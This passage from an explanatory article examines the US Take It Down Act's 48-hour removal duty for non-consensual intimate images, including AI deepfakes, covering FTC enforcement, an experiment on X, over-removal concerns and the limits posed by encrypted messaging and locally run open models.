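The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, is more specific. It makes publishing non-consensual intimate images a crime, whether real or AI-generated. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The rule covers most websites and apps that host user content, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), and each violation can cost a platform $53,088.

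According to National Law Review, a valid request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image and a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that it was not consensual. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies, but it doesn't have to look for new fakes of the same person.

An experiment on X suggests that a legal duty can make a large difference to whether platforms remove images. Researchers posted 50 AI-generated nudes of fictional people and reported half as copyright violations and half under X's own policy on non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 in the copyright group within 25 hours and none of the others in three weeks (Hindi, 2026, *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*). US law gives platforms strong reasons to act on copyright claims. The experiment covered only X and took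 place before the new deadline, so it cannot show how other platforms respond or how X handles requests now.

### Enforcement so far

The week before the deadline, the FTC wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, Google's parent Alphabet, TikTok and X, to remind them of the law. It also recommended that they share image hashes with StopNCII, according to The Record. Soon after the deadline, the FTC (2026) warned 12 nudify services that they appeared to be breaking the law by giving victims no way to request removal. A service might resolve that complaint by adding a request form while continuing to make fake nudes.

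Indicator checked 16 apps and platforms and found some way to report sexual deepfakes on all of them except Apple's App Store. Some forms were hard to find, and Bluesky's required an account. A platform can have a form and still not answer within 48 hours. Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026) reports that advocates still could not see how platforms decided what to remove.

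NCOSE campaigned for the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and its *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* reports the first seizures of website domains under the law. In September the FTC was still encouraging victims to report platforms that missed the deadline. By early December it did not appear to have brought a public case against a platform or published the number of complaints. So there is no good measure yet of how quickly platforms remove images or whether fewer people are being harmed.

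### The risk of removing lawful images

Critics of the Act think it will lead platforms to remove too much. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford University, told Indicator that the short deadline, large fines and protection for good-faith mistakes encourage platforms to "shoot first, ask questions never". She worries that people will file false requests targeting transgender people, sex workers who post consensual images, and political speech. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* adds that the Act doesn't require an appeal process or penalise people who make requests in bad faith.

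Suppose a platform earns $1 from keeping a lawful picture online and expects a $53,088 penalty for wrongly refusing a valid request. It would save money by removing any picture with more than about a 0.002% chance of being covered by the Act. If the FTC penalised only one wrongful refusal in 1,000, the expected penalty would be $53 and the threshold about 2%. Sahami and colleagues' spam filter, by contrast, blocked a message only when it was more than 99.9% likely to be spam.

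Supporters can answer that voluntary policies left victims waiting while their images spread, as the X experiment showed. A platform can restore a wrongly removed picture later, but it can't make viewers forget a sexual deepfake. However, the Act doesn't guarantee that the platform will restore the picture. Tech Policy Press published a middle position that companies should remove images quickly but also disclose more about their decisions and use that information to reduce mistakes. Appeals and penalties for knowingly false requests would address much of the objection without extending the 48-hour deadline.

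Pfefferkorn also expects politics to affect enforcement, and predicts that X will face few consequences because it is close to the US administration. Her prediction can't be tested yet because there have been no public cases against any platform. If she is right, the law will have the least effect on the company whose record most suggests it needs legal pressure.

### Where no company can filter

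With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message, so the company that carries it cannot run a detector on its servers. The company could put a detector on users' phones instead, but many privacy advocates object because a government could demand that the same software search for other things.

A recipient can still report an encrypted message, but the person pictured is often not a recipient. Indicator notes that many sexual deepfakes circulate in private groups through disappearing messages that victims cannot see. The 48-hour deadline does not help these victims, because it starts only when someone tells the platform where the image is.

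When someone runs an open model at home, no company receives the request or the finished picture. A platform can intervene only if the person later posts the image there, so it can't filter a picture that is only shown to classmates on a phone.
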